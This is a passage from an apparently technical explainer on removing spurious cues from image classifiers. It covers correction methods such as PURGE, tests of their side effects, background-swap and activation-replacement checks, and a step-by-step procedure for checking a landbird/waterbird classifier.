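| Qwen3.5, after | 72 | 75 | 58 | 68 |

Accuracy improved in every group after correction, but the influence of the cue hardly changed. When the object was absent, the cue lowered accuracy by 13, 12 and 11 points in the three models before correction, and by 11, 12 and 10 points afterwards.

The low starting scores also need explaining. LLaVA-1.6 reported the object in 55% of the pictures that had neither the object nor the cue, while Hosseini and colleagues measured 2.1% for the same model on a different collection. Some of PURGE's gain may therefore come from practice with this kind of picture and question.

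The measurements of side effects are more encouraging. On three benchmarks, the researchers compared LLaVA's answers to each question before and after correction.

| Benchmark | Questions | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench | 2,400 | 464 | 18 |
| POPE | 4,000 | 940 | 12 |
| AMBER | 4,000 | 1,342 | 14 |

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model avoids reporting things that aren't there, so they are a poor measure of how well it does on pictures where the water would rightly help to identify a distant boat. Another version of PURGE, which trains on pictures with the object or the background masked out, did more damage, lowering LLaVA's score on AMBER's questions about relations between objects from 69.6 to 57.2.

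No test directly measures whether the model still recognises the cue it was trained to discount. The closest evidence comes from questions about other objects in the scene, where LLaVA's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 91.3%. The main results come from single training runs, although repeated runs on less data varied little.

Removing a concept can also make a model worse at handling similar or related concepts. EraseBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests for this in image generators by erasing one concept and checking how well the generator still draws the related ones. Even leading erasure methods made some of those pictures worse. The results don't carry over directly to classifiers, but an engineer could test a classifier in a similar way, by checking whether it still recognises ice, wet sand and reflections after "water" is removed.

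### What the checks can detect

Measuring accuracy on each group shows whether the model performs equally well on all of them. If there are two known spurious features, the groups have to cover every combination of them, because the worst group can improve while another gets worse. Someone should label the test pictures by hand rather than let CLIP sort them with the correction phrase.

Swapping or removing the background tests whether the model's output depends on it. Checking only whether the answer changes can miss features the model relies on. In Alavi's experiment with eight spurious features, changing one rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed answers found none of the features in three of five runs, while a test based on changes in the score found all eight. Any edit may move the score a little, so the effect should be compared with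 that of a harmless edit of the same kind, such as swapping one forest for another. The test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits when Alavi used small pixel changes as the comparison, and none when he used harmless edits of the same kind.

Neither check will find a feature that nobody has thought of. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for unexpected associations in models like CLIP. The software writes a caption for each picture in a collection, extracts the things mentioned, and groups synonyms. It then ranks the pictures by their similarity to a query and compares the top of the ranking with the whole collection. For example, one model ranked smiling faces too highly for the query "good".

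The captions don't have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose 80% of the top pictures contain trees, compared with 50% of the collection, and the captioner mentions trees in 70% of the pictures that have them and 10% of those that don't. The captions will then mention trees in 58% of the top pictures and 40% of the collection. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 18, but trees are still mentioned more often in the top pictures. This assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets. If it tends to overlook trees behind large, clear birds, and pictures of those birds rank highest, the comparison can mislead.

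SPELUNKA comes closest to testing for a linear trace, but only along the direction of the query. It shows that pictures with trees rank higher on average, but this could also be because the birds in them are easier to see. When Parent and colleagues repeated the query "person" on a second set of faces, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction, so most of them don't depend on one collection. They studied image search, but the method should also work on a classifier if an engineer ranks the pictures by their score for one class.

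Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for associations inside a vision transformer. They train a second network to imitate part of it using a limited number of active features at a time, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The weights between these features form a "concept circuit". They multiply each weight by how often its two features are active together. A weight of 5 between features that are active together in 1% of cases becomes 0.05, while a weight of 1 between features that are active together in 30% of cases becomes 0.30.

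To check that the links matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet categories with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts didn't lower it. This is like a swap test inside the network, and it can cover features that have no pixels of their own. Seeing the answer change when someone removes a concept is stronger evidence than finding the concept in the circuit. They also report that intervening on spurious concepts improved results on Waterbirds by 11% over comparable methods.

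### What "removed" means in *Inference Dynamics*

The subtitle of Wang and Lu's paper, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, could suggest that corrected classifiers secretly go on using forests. Their main experiment concerns something else. They make a copy of a picture without the cue and run both versions through the same classifier. At one layer, they take the numbers at the cue's location in the original and replace them with those from the copy. Then they let the network finish and measure how much of the cue's effect has gone:

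W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the copy)

Suppose an image of a bird in a forest scores 5 for "landbird", and a copy without the forest scores 2. If replacing the activations at the forest's location in an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, W is 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 4.7, W is 0.1. By the late layer, information about the forest has spread to other locations, including the bird's own.

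In 86% to 93% of the cases tested, W fell to a low level, typically about 60% of the way through the network, and stayed there. W is 1 by definition when someone removes the cue from the picture itself, so this result doesn't mean that the cue still has an effect after that kind of removal.

The finding matters most for checks that look at one location late in the network. A saliency map made from late layers could highlight the bird even though some of the evidence there came from the forest. Such a map can miss the model's sensitivity to pixels, even though it seems to test for it, so gradients should go all the way back to the input pixels. The formula for W uses the swap test as its reference, since it compares the original picture with one that lacks the cue.

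Wang and Lu also report how much of a cue's effect remains after other corrections, such as 0.64 for Group DRO on Waterbirds. By their definition, an unmodified classifier should score exactly 1, but they report 0.89 for ordinary training. Without an explanation for that difference, the figures for other corrections are hard to interpret.

### Checking the bird classifier

Suppose an engineer has used the phrase "trees" to correct a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds. The following procedure combines the most useful checks.

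1. Decide where people will use the classifier, and how much accuracy it may lose on common pictures. Birdwatchers' photographs will mostly show birds in their usual surroundings, so a large loss there would matter.
2. Before retraining, inspect at least 100 of the helper model's decisions by hand, spread over all four groups. If 50 random decisions contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. With 100, the limit is about 3%, which is roughly what Alavi's classifier could tolerate with one spurious feature left.
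3. Measure accuracy on each group before and after the correction, and count the answers it fixed and the answers it broke. With 400 pictures in a group and an accuracy of 95%, the sampling error is about 1 point.
4. Paste each bird onto several forests and several lakes, and record the scores. Compare the change from forest to lake with the change from one forest to another.
5. Rank the landbirds by their score, and compare the top 100 with the rest, both before and after the correction. Anything that has become more common at the top, such as branches or evening light, could be the next spurious feature.
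6. Add or remove each suspect in the same pictures to see whether the score changes. If it does, divide the groups by that feature too and repeat step 3.
7. If the common groups have lost more than the limit from step 1, weaken the correction and measure again. If the score still depends on the forest but every group does well, look at the pictures before removing more, because the classifier may be using the scenery in a legitimate way.
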